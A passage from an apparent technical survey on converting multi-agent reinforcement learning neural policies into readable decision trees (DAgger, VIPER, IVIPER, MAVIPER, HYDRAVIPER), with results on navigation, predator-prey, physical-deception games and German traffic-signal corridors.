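A trial would also have exposed the frozen cook, in the first game with a partner who used the counter. A limit on idle time could have made the agent move, but would not have made it take the ingredient. The hard part is thinking to try a game that involves the counter. A reader who saw that a tree had no test for what was on the counter would have a reason to try one, although an experienced player might do so anyway.

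Staged rollout has a further problem when the agents form a team. Introducing new signals one junction at a time is cautious, but the first agent would then operate beside old fixed-time signals that were not part of its training. In Tessera and colleagues' prediction game, fixed partners roughly halved the recurrent agents' score. A junction's performance alone might therefore not predict its performance in the full team. Switching on the whole corridor at quiet hours avoids this problem, but does not test the agents in heavy traffic, where coordination matters most.

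Runtime limits can disturb a team in a similar way. When a limit overrides one agent, that agent's neighbours receive traffic in a pattern that may not have occurred in training. Engineers can reduce this problem by training with the limits in place. They should also count how often each limit takes effect, because if the two-minute rule ends most red lights, the learned policy is contributing little to the control of the junction.

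Inspection adds more when engineers cannot list the unacceptable outcomes beforehand. For a single junction, they can list most of them, and limits combined with thorough testing are probably enough to prevent most of these outcomes. The list is much harder to complete for a corridor, where several rules combine to cause blockages, or for agents that meet new partners and opponents. In these cases, an expert who can read the policies is more likely to think of the right test.

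## Copying one agent's neural policy into a decision tree

An expert can read an agent's policy as rules only after the neural network (the teacher) is converted into a decision tree (the student). The obvious method, plain imitation, is to run the teacher for many episodes, record each observation with the teacher's action, and fit a tree that predicts the action from the observation. The tree may agree with the teacher on 98% of the recorded observations and still perform badly once it controls the agent.

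### How a student drifts off course

The recordings contain only situations that the teacher reached. In cooperative navigation, a good teacher probably slows down in time to stop on its landmark, so the data include few observations of an agent overshooting at speed. A student that brakes one step late ends up in that situation. It then takes whatever action the matching leaf holds, which may carry it further from the landmark.

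Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. Suppose each of $T$ steps can cost at most 1, and the student disagrees with the teacher at a fraction $\epsilon$ of the steps in the teacher's own runs. If $J$ is the total cost of a run, then

$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + T^2\epsilon.$$

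One factor of $T$ counts the steps where a mistake can happen, and the other counts the steps that a mistake can spoil. With 25 steps and a 2% error rate, a run would lose 0.5 steps on average if each mistake spoiled only its own step, but the bound allows an average loss of 12.5. The loss reaches 12.5 if all the errors fall on the first step, so that half the runs go wrong there and lose all 25 steps.

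The problem is milder in many tasks, but Ross and colleagues saw it in two video games. In a racing game, a simple controller copied a human player's steering on a track that floats in space. Recording more of the player's laps didn't make the controller fall off less often, because the laps were much alike and had no examples of recovering from a mistake. In a Super Mario game, the teacher was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The student often got stuck right against an obstacle, where the teacher had never been.

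Researchers still use plain imitation, sometimes with good reason. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, copied the networks of simulated drones into separate trees that matched 97.9% of held-out decisions. They use the trees as models to check the networks rather than replace them, so agreement on the networks' own decisions matters more than it would for a tree that takes control. Each tree needed about 1,800 tests to reach that agreement, too many for anyone to read in full.

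### Letting the student act and the teacher label

Ross and colleagues correct the drift with an algorithm called *DAgger*, short for "dataset aggregation". In the first round the teacher acts, and the algorithm fits a student to the recordings, as in plain imitation. In every later round the student acts. The algorithm records what the teacher would have done in each situation the student reaches, adds these records to the earlier ones, and fits a new student to all of them. If the student overshoots landmark A to the right, the teacher's label is probably "move left", and the next student learns from that example.

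A neural network is a convenient teacher for a decision tree because it can label thousands of situations with little computation. A human teacher would have to say how they would steer a vehicle they were not controlling.

In the racing game, the DAgger controller stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. The theoretical guarantee also improves, to an extra cost of at most $uT\epsilon_N$ plus a constant, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. When the teacher can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and this bound grows with $T$ instead of $T^2$. But $u$ may be as large as $T$ if a single mistake can ruin the rest of the run, and the bound then grows with $T^2$ again.

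The other term, $\epsilon_N$, is the error rate of the best possible student on all the situations collected. More data may not eliminate this error for readable policies, because a tree of depth four may be too small to match the teacher.

### Spending a small tree on the decisions that matter

DAgger in its basic form counts every disagreement with the teacher as one error, whatever its consequences. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) uses a small constructed problem to show why this can mislead. In effect, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor, with a door to the best prize near the left end and a slightly smaller prize at the right end. The teacher goes left and takes the door. A student that always moves left has fewer errors than one that always moves right, because it disagrees with the teacher only at the door, while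 the other disagrees almost everywhere. But the student that moves left walks past the door and earns nothing, while the one that moves right earns the slightly smaller prize.

The teacher's Q-values contain the missing information. Let $V^*_t(s)$ be the total reward the teacher expects from situation $s$ at step $t$, which equals the Q-value of its own chosen action. For any student $\hat\pi$,

$$V^*_0(s_0) - V^{\hat\pi}_0(s_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}\big[V^*_t(s_t) - Q^*_t(s_t, \hat\pi(s_t))\big],$$

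where the $s_t$ are the situations that the *student* visits. The student's whole shortfall is therefore the sum of what its actions give up, one step at a time, according to the teacher's Q-values.

Bastani and colleagues built this idea into VIPER, a version of DAgger for decision trees. VIPER gives each situation a weight, the gap between the teacher's value and the value of the worst available action:

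$$w(s) = V^*(s) - \min_a Q^*(s,a).$$

The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Roll out: run the latest student for several episodes, or the teacher in the first round.
2. Relabel: record the teacher's action for every situation in those episodes.
3. Aggregate: add the records to those from earlier rounds.
4. Resample: draw a training set from all the records, choosing each with probability proportional to $w(s)$.
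5. Fit a tree to that training set with CART, a standard algorithm that adds one test at a time and picks the test that best separates the actions.
6. After the last round, compare the trees from all the rounds and keep the best.

Suppose the ball in the video game Pong is far away, and the teacher's Q-values for two possible moves are 10 and 9.5, so the weight is 0.5. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the values are 10 and 2, so the weight is 8. VIPER samples the second situation 16 times as often as the first. If the records contain 100 distant balls and 10 close ones, the close ones make up 9% of the records but about 62% of the resampled training set. If the tree has room for one more test, that test will probably apply to the close balls.

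The weight is conservative because it is based on the worst action the student could choose. With Q-values of 10, 9.9 and 2, the weight is again 8, but a tree that confuses only the first two actions loses just 0.1 each time. A small tree could therefore waste a test on telling those two actions apart.

When a teacher network outputs only a probability for each action, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithms of those probabilities in place of Q-values. If the network gives two actions probabilities of 99% and 1%, the gap between the logarithms is 4.6; at 55% and 45% it is 0.2. This substitute seems weaker, since a network can give one action a very high probability even when the choice hardly matters.

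DAgger's guarantee doesn't carry over to VIPER, because it requires a kind of loss function that decision trees lack. Later trees may be worse than earlier ones, so it matters which tree is selected at the end.

### What a small tree can and cannot copy

In Pong, Bastani and colleagues gave the trees numerical features such as the ball's position and velocity, and ran VIPER for 80 rounds of ten episodes. The score is points won minus points lost, so 21 is perfect. They compared the smallest trees that reached a given score:

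| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

These counts include leaves, so a full tree has 31 nodes at depth four and 127 at depth six. VIPER therefore lost only one point at a size that an expert could perhaps still read, and it needed six times as many nodes to win that point.

Small trees do worse on some other tasks. *DiPRL* (2026) tested VIPER with a maximum depth of six, copying networks trained by a common method called PPO. It reports that the trees matched the networks at balancing a pole on a cart. The trees scored 0.55 against the networks' 0.97 in a task that requires fetching a key to open a door, and 164 against 283 in landing a spacecraft. On one of the walking-robot tasks, however, the trees scored higher than the networks, 329 against 174.

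A larger gap can arise when the teacher's strategy is too complicated for the tree. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, studied an agent that crosses a slippery 12-by-12 grid containing holes. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 1, VIPER's trees of depth three scored 0.19. Trees of the same depth that a solver optimised directly for reward scored 0.68. The teacher often passed through the right-hand part of the grid, and VIPER used some of the tree's few leaves to copy its moves there. But the student never got that far and fell into holes on the left that those leaves might have helped it avoid. VIPER keeps the teacher's episodes from the first round in its data, which probably contributes to the problem.

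The best small tree may behave differently from the best policy of any size, which Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025) call an imitation gap in *SPOT*. The gap doesn't affect every task. VIPER scored at least 0.98 on four of the 13 tasks that Vos and Verwer tried.

### One student among teachers

VIPER is designed for a single agent. Milani and colleagues extend it to teams with IVIPER, which runs VIPER separately for each agent while the other agents keep their teacher networks. Because those networks have finished training, the student's teammates and opponents act as part of an unchanging environment.

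The extension requires three changes when the teachers come from centralised training. First, each record in the dataset contains the observations of all the agents and the actions that all the teacher networks would choose, because the central critic uses them to calculate Q-values. The tree still tests only its own agent's observation.

The second change is that one student acts among teachers during the rollouts. Only the student's actions need relabelling, because the other agents already follow their teachers' policies.

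The third change is in the weight. For agent $i$ it becomes

$$w_i(x) = V_i^*(x) - \min_{a_i} Q_i^*(x, a_i, a^*_{-i}),$$

where $x$ contains everyone's observations and $a^*_{-i}$ is the list of actions that the other agents' teachers choose. Suppose agents 2 and 3 are about to collide in cooperative navigation while agent 1 sits safely on its landmark. If the minimum ranged over all 125 combinations of the three agents' actions, it could pick up mistakes by agents 2 and 3 that agent 1 can do nothing about. Fixing their actions leaves only agent 1's five options, so the weight measures how much its own choice matters.

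To evaluate the trees, Milani and colleagues define the *individual performance ratio*. It is the team's performance when one agent uses its tree and everyone else uses teacher networks, divided by the performance when all the agents use teacher networks:

$$\frac{U_Z(\hat\pi_i, \pi^*_{-i})}{U_Z(\pi^*)}$$

Here $U_Z$ is the performance of agent $i$'s team, $Z$. A ratio of 1 means that replacing one network with a tree did not change the team's performance, and ratios above 1 are possible. For measures where lower is better, such as distance from a landmark, the fraction has to be inverted to have the same meaning.

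They tested maximum depths of two, four and six on three tasks in the same simple two-dimensional world as cooperative navigation. In *physical deception*, two defenders try to cover two targets, while an adversary tries to reach the true target without knowing which one it is. In *predator-prey*, two slow predators chase two faster prey.

| Task and team | Measure | IVIPER compared with plain imitation |
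|---|---|---|
| Physical deception, defenders | episodes in which they cover both targets at once | better at every depth |
| Physical deception, adversary | episodes in which it reaches the true target | similar |
| Cooperative navigation | distances from landmarks to the nearest agent | similar |
| Predator-prey, predators | number of times they touch prey | clearly better at depths four and six |
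| Predator-prey, prey | number of times predators touch them | similar |

At depth six, IVIPER's average ratio was above 0.75 for every team except the adversary in physical deception. Plain imitation does well where the right behaviour is simple, and Milani and colleagues think this explains the adversary's result.

The ratio also depends on how much the teachers can compensate for a weak student. In cooperative navigation, a weak student may leave one landmark uncovered while two teachers cover the others, so the team's total distance changes only moderately. In physical deception, the whole episode fails if one defender misses its target. High ratios on different tasks are therefore not directly comparable.

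### Why trees that work alone can fail together

Two defenders with teacher networks succeeded in 90% of episodes against a neural adversary. Their success rate fell to 32% when Milani and colleagues replaced both networks with IVIPER trees of depth four.

They examined the trees' tests to find the reason. Across five training runs, both IVIPER defenders relied mostly on features of the same target, the one the adversary was trying to find. Either tree might work well beside a teacher network. If the teacher goes to whichever target its partner leaves open, a student that always heads for the true target will succeed. When both defenders are such students, they both go to the true target and leave the other uncovered. This may also reveal the true target to the neural adversary, which reached it in 77% of episodes against the IVIPER defenders, compared with 62% against the teachers.

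This is the same drift that occurs in plain imitation, but it has a different cause. IVIPER's data include situations that follow from the student's own mistakes, because the student acts during training, but none that follow from a teammate's mistakes, because the teammates are always teachers. The weights have the same limitation, since they measure how much an action hurts performance when everyone else acts as a teacher would. Chen and colleagues point out that we cannot assume a student's teammates will perform well when students are deployed together. MAVIPER and HYDRAVIPER, two related methods, therefore take the whole team into account during training.

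An expert would have to compare the two defenders' trees to notice the fault, because guarding the true target is sensible for either defender alone.

How much this matters depends on the task. In tests by Chen and colleagues with trees of depth four, teams made up entirely of IVIPER trees had a 31% higher penalty than the teacher networks in cooperative navigation. On the seven junctions in Ingolstadt, however, the average queue was 21.5 with IVIPER trees and 23.0 with the teachers, a difference within the margin of error. One likely reason is that a junction's queues depend mostly on its own signals, so its tree can work reasonably well even when the neighbouring trees are imperfect.

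## Training the trees of a team to coordinate

IVIPER trains each tree alongside teacher networks, so neither of the two defenders' trees was trained with a partner that was also a small tree. Two other methods train a team's trees to work together: MAVIPER, which Milani and colleagues introduced with IVIPER in 2022, and HYDRAVIPER, which Chen and colleagues published in 2025. Both methods keep VIPER's basic cycle of running the students, relabelling and refitting.

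### How MAVIPER grows trees side by side

MAVIPER first changes the simulated runs so that, after the first round, every agent acts using its latest tree. If agent 2's tree makes it overshoot landmark B in cooperative navigation and drift towards C, agent 1's data will include that situation, labelled with the action agent 1's teacher would take.

Each round then continues as follows:

1. Each agent draws its own training set from the common records, favouring those with a high weight.
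2. Agent 1's tree grows by one level, then agent 2's, and so on in turn until every tree reaches its maximum depth.
3. Before a tree gets its next level, MAVIPER goes through that agent's records and predicts which action every agent's *finished* tree will choose in each.
4. It removes the records in which too few of those predictions match the teachers' actions.
5. It chooses the tests that best separate the teacher's actions in the records that remain.

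After the last round, MAVIPER keeps the set of trees that performed best together. All the trees in the set come from the same round.

Step 3 is difficult because the trees are unfinished. MAVIPER sends an agent's observation down its partial tree until it reaches a node with no test. It then fits a temporary tree to the records for that node and uses the temporary tree's action as the prediction. Growing the trees one level at a time keeps them equally complete. If agent 1's tree were finished first, all its tests would depend on guesses about teammates whose trees had no tests.

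For step 4, Milani and colleagues set the minimum number of correct predictions at one less than the number of agents. Suppose the teachers in cooperative navigation would send agent 1 right, agent 2 up and agent 3 left. The record stays if the finished trees will probably get the first two actions right and the third wrong. If only agent 1's tree will probably be right, the record is removed and does not influence agent 1's next test.

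The reasoning is that one agent's correct action may achieve little when its teammates are wrong, so a small tree's tests should be used for other situations. This seems sensible for a task like physical deception, where one misplaced defender ruins the episode. But MAVIPER also discards the situations in which a teammate's tree is about to fail, which may be when an agent most needs to compensate. Even with those situations included, it could teach little compensation, because its labels are the teachers' actions, and each teacher learned to act beside other teachers.

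The weight changes too. IVIPER assumes that the other agents will do what their teachers would do. MAVIPER averages over everything they might do:

$$w_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}}\Big[Q_i^*(x, a_i^*, a_{-i}) - \min_{a_i} Q_i^*(x, a_i, a_{-i})\Big]$$

Here $a_i^*$ is the action of agent $i$'s teacher, and $a_{-i}$ is the actions of all other agents. A record gets a high weight if agent $i$'s choice matters across many possible actions by the others. In tasks with opponents, MAVIPER predicts only the trees of teammates and averages over the opponents' actions. The published formula for that case leaves the teammates' actions unspecified.

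### How well whole teams of trees performed

Milani and colleagues trained teacher networks with MADDPG, the central-critic method of Lowe and colleagues. They then ran each tree-learning method ten times with different random seeds, at maximum depths of two, four and six, and scored the trees over 100 episodes. The ten runs show how much the tree learning varies, but not how much the results depend on the convention those particular teachers had learned.

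To measure coordination, they replaced every member of a team at once. The *joint performance ratio* is the team's performance when all its members use trees, divided by its performance when they all use teacher networks:

$$\frac{U_Z(\hat\pi_Z, \pi^*_{-Z})}{U_Z(\pi^*)}$$

Agents outside team $Z$ keep their teacher networks in both cases. The paper plots these ratios without printing the numbers, but its average scores for trees of depth four are enough to work some of them out:

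| Team | MAVIPER | IVIPER | Plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders in physical deception | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Predators | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Prey (ratio inverted, because fewer touches are better) | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.44 |

The result is by far the clearest for the defenders, where MAVIPER's pair covered both targets in 76% of episodes, more than twice as often as IVIPER's pair. Even with MAVIPER, the predators made only about half as many touches as their teachers. Milani and colleagues note that good behaviour in this task is hard to fit into a small tree because each agent observes 22 or 24 numbers. The figures for the prey are noisy, and MAVIPER's lead over IVIPER in that role was not statistically significant at depth four.

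In cooperative navigation, MAVIPER's teams did better than IVIPER's at every tree depth, although the two methods had been about equal when only one agent at a time used a tree. This suggests that MAVIPER produced trees that work together better, because better individual trees should have given it an advantage in both tests.

Milani and colleagues also removed MAVIPER's two main ingredients one at a time, using the defenders' trees at depth four. Performance fell when they dropped the predictions of teammates' trees and when they went back to IVIPER's weight. Both drops were most noticeable when the two trees played together.

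At depth six, MAVIPER, IVIPER and plain imitation earned about the same reward as defenders, but MAVIPER had the highest success rate. The reward depends partly on how the adversary does, so a weak defence can score well against an adversary that plays badly. Comparing the methods by reward alone would therefore miss the difference in coordination.

### What the defenders' trees paid attention to

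To see what the defenders watched, Milani and colleagues calculated each feature's *importance*, which reflects how much the tests on that feature help to separate the actions. IVIPER's defenders both concentrated on the true target. In MAVIPER's trees of the same depth, defender 1 most commonly concentrated on one target and defender 2 on the other.

This is about the simplest division of labour the task allows. A domain expert who knew that the defenders must split up could look at a small grid of numbers before running any episodes and get a usable answer about which target each defender watches.

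Milani and colleagues offer the divided attention as a partial explanation for MAVIPER's success, but they did not test it, for example by forcing one of IVIPER's trees to use the neglected target. A feature's importance also doesn't show how the tree uses it. A defender could in principle attend closely to a target in order to stay away from it, and the expert would have to read the tree's tests to rule this out.

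Although MAVIPER's defenders divided the targets, their opponent could still often read them. The neural adversary reached the true target in 71% of episodes, less often than against IVIPER's trees but more often than against the teachers. In a tougher test, Milani and colleagues froze the defenders' trees and trained a new neural adversary specifically to beat them. MAVIPER's defenders conceded the least to such an adversary at all three tree depths. For uses like cyber defence, where an attacker can study the system, this result is probably more relevant than the score against one fixed opponent.

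### One weight for the whole team

HYDRAVIPER drops the predictions and the turn-taking. It tries to get coordination from the choice of training data alone. For each record it takes the average of the team members' Q-values, $\bar Q^*_\ell$, and compares the teachers' joint action with the worst joint action the team could take:

$$w_\ell(x) = \bar V^*_\ell(x) - \min_{a_\ell} \bar Q^*_\ell(x, a_\ell, a^*_{-\ell})$$

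Here $\ell$ is the team, $a_\ell$ is a list of actions for all its members, and agents outside the team follow their teachers. HYDRAVIPER draws one training set with these weights and uses it for every member. It then fits each member's tree separately with CART, using only that member's observations and its teacher's actions.

A small example shows how the three weights differ. Two agents face two targets and receive 1 if they split up and 0 otherwise:

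| | Agent 2 goes to A | Agent 2 goes to B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 goes to A** | 0 | 1 |
| **Agent 1 goes to B** | 1 | 0 |

The teachers send agent 1 to A and agent 2 to B. IVIPER holds agent 2 at B, so agent 1 earns 1 by following its teacher and 0 otherwise, and the weight is the difference, 1. MAVIPER also includes the case in which agent 2 goes to A. In that case, following the teacher is the worst thing agent 1 can do, so the difference is 0. If the two cases count equally, the average weight is 0.5. HYDRAVIPER compares the teachers' joint action, worth 1, with the worst joint action, worth 0, so its weight is 1.

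Only the relative sizes of weights matter, so a weight of 0.5 is not necessarily a low priority. Two more invented situations are useful for comparison. In the first, either agent can block a gap, both teachers move to block it, and the team receives a reward of 1 if at least one agent blocks it. In the second, agent 2 must brake to avoid a crash, and agent 1 is too far away to affect the outcome.

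| Situation | Agent 1's weight in IVIPER | In MAVIPER | In HYDRAVIPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents must split up | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| At least one agent must block the gap | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Only agent 2 can prevent the crash | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The gap example shows IVIPER's weakness most clearly. Each agent's weight is 0 because a teacher would always block the gap if that agent didn't. Neither tree therefore trains on the situation, so the gap may go unblocked once both trees are in control. The other two methods avoid this problem.

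HYDRAVIPER has the opposite problem in the last row. It fills agent 1's training set with records in which agent 1's action makes no difference, and a tree of depth four has few tests to spare for them. IVIPER holds the other agents' actions fixed to avoid this. Chen and colleagues tested this trade-off by putting IVIPER's weight back into HYDRAVIPER. The trees then did worse in both tasks shown in their main comparison, cooperative navigation and the three junctions in Cologne, though the difference was smaller in Cologne.

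### Fewer simulated runs

Most of the remaining changes save computing time. A method that needs a day to produce new trees is hard to use when an engineer wants to inspect them, change something and try again.

HYDRAVIPER first reduces the number of episodes needed to collect training data. A record in which the team's actions make no difference has a weight of 0, and Chen and colleagues prove that it keeps this weight in every later round, because the teachers' Q-values never change. HYDRAVIPER therefore counts the records with a weight at or near 0 and collects only enough new episodes to replace them. Suppose the teachers play 50 episodes of 25 steps in the first round, and 200 of the 1,250 records have a weight at or near 0. The second round then needs 8 new episodes instead of 50. If the share of such records stays the same, the number of new episodes rises slowly as the collection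 grows, to 28 in the tenth round. A larger share of the episodes can then be played in later rounds, when the trees are closer to their final form and visit the situations they will meet in use.

The second saving concerns the choice between candidates. A hundred rounds produce a hundred sets of trees, and since later sets aren't always better, someone has to test them. Testing all of them equally wastes runs on obviously bad ones. HYDRAVIPER treats the choice as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines while paying for every pull. After a few runs with each set, it gives the next run to the set with the highest value of

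$$\hat\mu_m + \sqrt{\frac{c \ln B}{n_m}},$$

where $\hat\mu_m$ is the average score of set $m$ so far, $n_m$ is the number of runs it has had, $B$ is the total budget and $c$ is a constant. This rule, called UCB for "upper confidence bound", gives a bonus to sets that have had few runs. With a budget of 5,000 and $c = 4$, a set that averages −5.8 per step after 18 runs has an upper bound of about −4.4. One that averages −5.6 after 100 runs has a bound of about −5.0. The first set gets the next run, although its average is worse, because its true score is less certain.

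According to Chen and colleagues, UCB's theoretical guarantee would require a $c$ of about 220 in cooperative navigation. The bonus after 18 runs would then be about 10, much larger than any realistic difference between sets. They gave up the guarantee and chose a $c$ of 4 because it worked best. They also can't have used the published formula for the first few runs when they trained on traffic, because it requires 14 runs with each set, or 1,400 runs for a hundred sets, and the whole budget was 1,000.

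### Results on landmarks and on two German corridors

Chen and colleagues compared the methods on four tasks, using ten random seeds and trees of depth four. Lower figures are better in every row except the defenders' reward.

| Task and measure | Teachers | IVIPER | MAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation, penalty | 122.67 | 160.87 | 144.35 | 144.48 |
| Physical deception, defenders' reward | 8.19 | 6.94 | 7.74 | 7.72 |
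| Cologne, queue length | 18.94 | 22.06 | 25.85 | 16.72 |
| Ingolstadt, queue length | 23.01 | 21.51 | 24.26 | 19.77 |
| Cooperative navigation, training time in seconds | | 2,445 | 21,189 | 206 |
| Ingolstadt, training time in seconds | | 75,928 | 58,676 | 11,264 |

In cooperative navigation, MAVIPER and HYDRAVIPER roughly halved the extra penalty that IVIPER's trees incurred, but both still did about 18% worse than the teachers. MAVIPER took nearly six hours to reach this result, while HYDRAVIPER took less than three and a half minutes. In physical deception, the uncertainty ranges of all three tree methods overlap. Chen and colleagues scored this task by reward, which had already failed to show differences between defenders in the earlier study.

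More surprisingly, traffic queues in Ingolstadt were 14% shorter with HYDRAVIPER's trees than with the neural networks they were copying, a difference well outside the margin of error. Queues in Cologne were also shorter on average with the trees, but the margins of error overlap.

HYDRAVIPER's trees may have beaten their neural teachers partly because of selection. They were picked from a hundred candidate sets according to their queues in the same simulated rush hour, which could favour trees that happen to suit that hour. Selection can't be the whole explanation, because IVIPER and MAVIPER also picked the best of their candidates and did not clearly beat the teachers. The neural policies probably also had some room for improvement. The result is still good evidence that readable signal policies need not lengthen queues in this scenario, but weaker evidence about other times of day.

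Chen and colleagues report that trees trained only to imitate the teachers produced average traffic queues of 138 in Cologne and 169 in Ingolstadt, compared with about 20 for the other methods. The teachers probably never let such long queues form, so the recordings contained no examples of clearing them.

MAVIPER, which did so well with the defenders, had the longest average queues of the three methods that let the students act. Chen and colleagues do not explain why. MAVIPER's filter may be part of the reason, if they kept the original threshold. Suppose each tree has an 80% chance of matching its teacher, independently of the others. With three agents, the filter keeps records in which at least two trees match, and removes about 10%. With seven agents, at least six trees must match, and the filter removes 42%, which could leave too little data to train the larger team.

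### Dividing seven junctions into two groups

HYDRAVIPER has its own difficulty with large teams, because it has to check every combination of the members' actions for every record to find the worst joint action. That is 1,944 combinations per record in Ingolstadt, and it would be about 3.5 billion for twenty junctions with three phases each.

Chen and colleagues therefore split the agents into clusters and treat each cluster as a separate team. They build a network with stronger links between more closely related agents. METIS, a standard program, then divides the network into groups of similar size while keeping the total strength of the cut links as low as possible. For traffic, the links can be the roads. Alternatively, HYDRAVIPER can measure how much one agent's action changes another's Q-values and link the pairs that affect each other most.

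Dividing Ingolstadt's junctions into two clusters gives 72 combinations of actions in the larger cluster and 27 in the smaller, so HYDRAVIPER checks 99 combinations per record instead of 1,944 (72 × 27). Training time fell by up to 47%, much less than the number of combinations, presumably because the traffic simulation takes most of the remaining time. Queues stayed about as short as before. When Chen and colleagues assigned junctions to clusters at random, the results varied widely, so it matters which junctions are grouped together.

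Clustering by the road map put junctions 1 to 3 in one cluster and 4 to 7 in the other, the same division the researchers had made by hand. The clusters based on Q-values did slightly better and sometimes grouped junctions that are not neighbours. A traffic engineer might use such a grouping as a hint about which distant signals to examine together.

Clustering brings back some of IVIPER's weakness, because when HYDRAVIPER chooses the final trees for one cluster, the junctions in the other cluster follow their teacher networks. Trees from the two clusters act together during training, but the selection step doesn't test whether the two chosen sets work well together. An engineer should test all the chosen trees together on the complete corridor before relying on them.

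The largest coordinated team that Chen and colleagues knew of in interpretable MARL had seven agents. Researchers who use neural networks simulate dozens or hundreds of junctions, and in one case 2,510.

### Reading one of the Ingolstadt trees

Chen and colleagues print one of HYDRAVIPER's trees, with eleven leaves, for a junction in Ingolstadt. Each of its ten tests checks whether more than a certain number of vehicles are queuing for a particular movement, such as the left turn from the westbound side street. The first test is for that left turn. If at most one vehicle is waiting to make it, the tree mostly handles north–south traffic on the main road; otherwise it handles traffic turning out of the side street. Chen and colleagues call such trees "intuitively sensible", and the general logic is easy to follow.

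However, the tree has some gaps when compared with the engineer's checklist for traffic signals. None of its ten tests involves how long anyone has waited or which phase is currently green, so it could keep an approach on red indefinitely or switch back and forth between phases, as the invented tree could. One of the three phases in the tree appears in only one leaf, so an engineer would want to know whether the vehicles that depend on it could wait indefinitely. These gaps don't prove that the junction misbehaves, but an engineer could investigate each one with a specific simulation.

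The tree also has no test on a neighbouring junction, so any coordination HYDRAVIPER achieved came from choosing tests and thresholds that work well alongside the other six trees. Together, seven trees of depth four can contain up to 105 tests, which an engineer could perhaps still review in an afternoon but not take in at a glance.

Nobody has tested whether engineers would notice any of this. Milani and colleagues and Chen and colleagues measured scores and computing time, and neither study included human readers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and call for user studies with the people who would rely on the trees. The traffic trees have also run only in simulation, which is normal for the field. Chen (2025), the lead author of the HYDRAVIPER paper, observes in the doctoral thesis *Rethinking the Design of Human-Centric AI Systems for Deployment in Transportation* that most state-of-the-art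 algorithms in the AI literature have never been physically deployed. A separate project in the thesis imposes safety constraints on learned signal policies by adjusting the actions they choose. Such constraints could cover some of the gaps that an engineer finds in a tree.

### Teams of drones and robots in 2026

More recent work has moved to agents that communicate, but it does not always train their trees jointly. Farooq and Iqbal trained large trees to imitate the networks of simulated drones, fitting each drone's tree separately. The drones move on a 20-by-20 grid, send each other short coded messages and try to reach three targets. The trees' rare mismatches with the networks were unevenly spread. In the five-drone team, 68% occurred when a drone had at least three others within communication range, where coordination is presumably hardest.

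Their results suggest that these few errors mattered more for teamwork than for safety. In a mathematical model built from the trees, the team reached all three targets in 43.8% of episodes, compared with 48.2% for the original networks in simulation. The collision rates were 0.3% and 0.2%, respectively.

Farooq and Iqbal also required the drones to specialise in at least 75% of episodes, with some staying much closer to a target than others. The model gave 68.8%. To find out why, they looked at the parts of the trees that govern these decisions. The most common tests there concerned the distance to the nearest target and the number of drones in range, and none concerned which drone was supposed to take which target. Each drone was taking whatever target was convenient. They suggest adding the assigned target as an input, which would require retraining. As with the defenders, the useful clue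 was which tests the trees lacked. The published comparison with the networks does not cover this requirement, so the networks may well have had the same fault.

Another option is to train a tree directly on the task, without a teacher. *Cognition to Control* (2026), a study of humanoid robots that carry objects with people, did this for a team of three carriers. The tree policy succeeded in 70.3% of trials, compared with 74.7% for a neural policy. The tree is much harder to read than those above because each test compares a weighted sum of all the inputs with a threshold, and each leaf holds a formula for eleven continuous adjustments to the robot's movement. An engineer could trace an action to its leaf and still struggle to explain why the policy produced it.

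## Learning readable trees directly, without a teacher network

MAVIPER and HYDRAVIPER train trees to copy teacher networks' actions, which works poorly when the teachers' strategy is too complex for a small tree. A tree trained directly on the task's reward can learn a simpler strategy that fits its size. On Vos and Verwer's slippery grid, trees optimised for reward did far better than VIPER's.

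Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *MIXRTs*, add that imitation forces a trade-off between keeping the tree simple and copying the network accurately. But teacher networks have the advantage that they have finished training, so their outputs stay the same from round to round, whereas agents that learn together from reward keep changing one another's environment.

### Why yes/no tests block the gradient

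The algorithm that trains a neural network calculates the *gradient*, which is how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the score, and then moves every parameter slightly in the better direction. This fails for a yes/no test in a tree. Suppose an agent moves right if landmark A's horizontal offset is above 0.30. Raising the threshold to 0.31 changes no action unless one of the recorded offsets lies between the two values, so the calculated gradient is zero and the algorithm can't tell whether 0.40 would be better. It also can't move in small steps from testing a landmark's offset to testing a teammate's.

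Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, used trees whose tests are smooth during training. Each node computes a *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

$$\mu(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\beta^\top x - \phi)}}$$

Here $x$ is the observation, $\beta$ holds one weight per feature, $\phi$ is the threshold and $\alpha$ sets the curve's steepness. The node sends a share $\mu$ of the decision down the "yes" branch and the rest down the "no" branch. Each leaf holds a probability for every action, and the tree outputs the average of these probabilities across all leaves, weighted by the share that reaches each leaf.

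The threshold $\phi$ now has a useful gradient. In a tree with one test, the probability of an action changes with $\phi$ at a rate of $-\alpha\mu(1-\mu)(p_{\text{yes}} - p_{\text{no}})$, where $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$ are that action's probabilities in the two leaves. The rate is largest in magnitude when $\mu$ is one half, so observations near the boundary have the most influence on the threshold.

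Silva and colleagues recommend training such trees with policy gradients, which adjust the action probabilities directly, instead of Q-learning, which fits Q-values. They analyzed a small problem with four positions in a row, where the best threshold is 2.5. The policy gradient's update was zero only near 2.5, while Q-learning's was also zero at four wrong thresholds, where training could stall.

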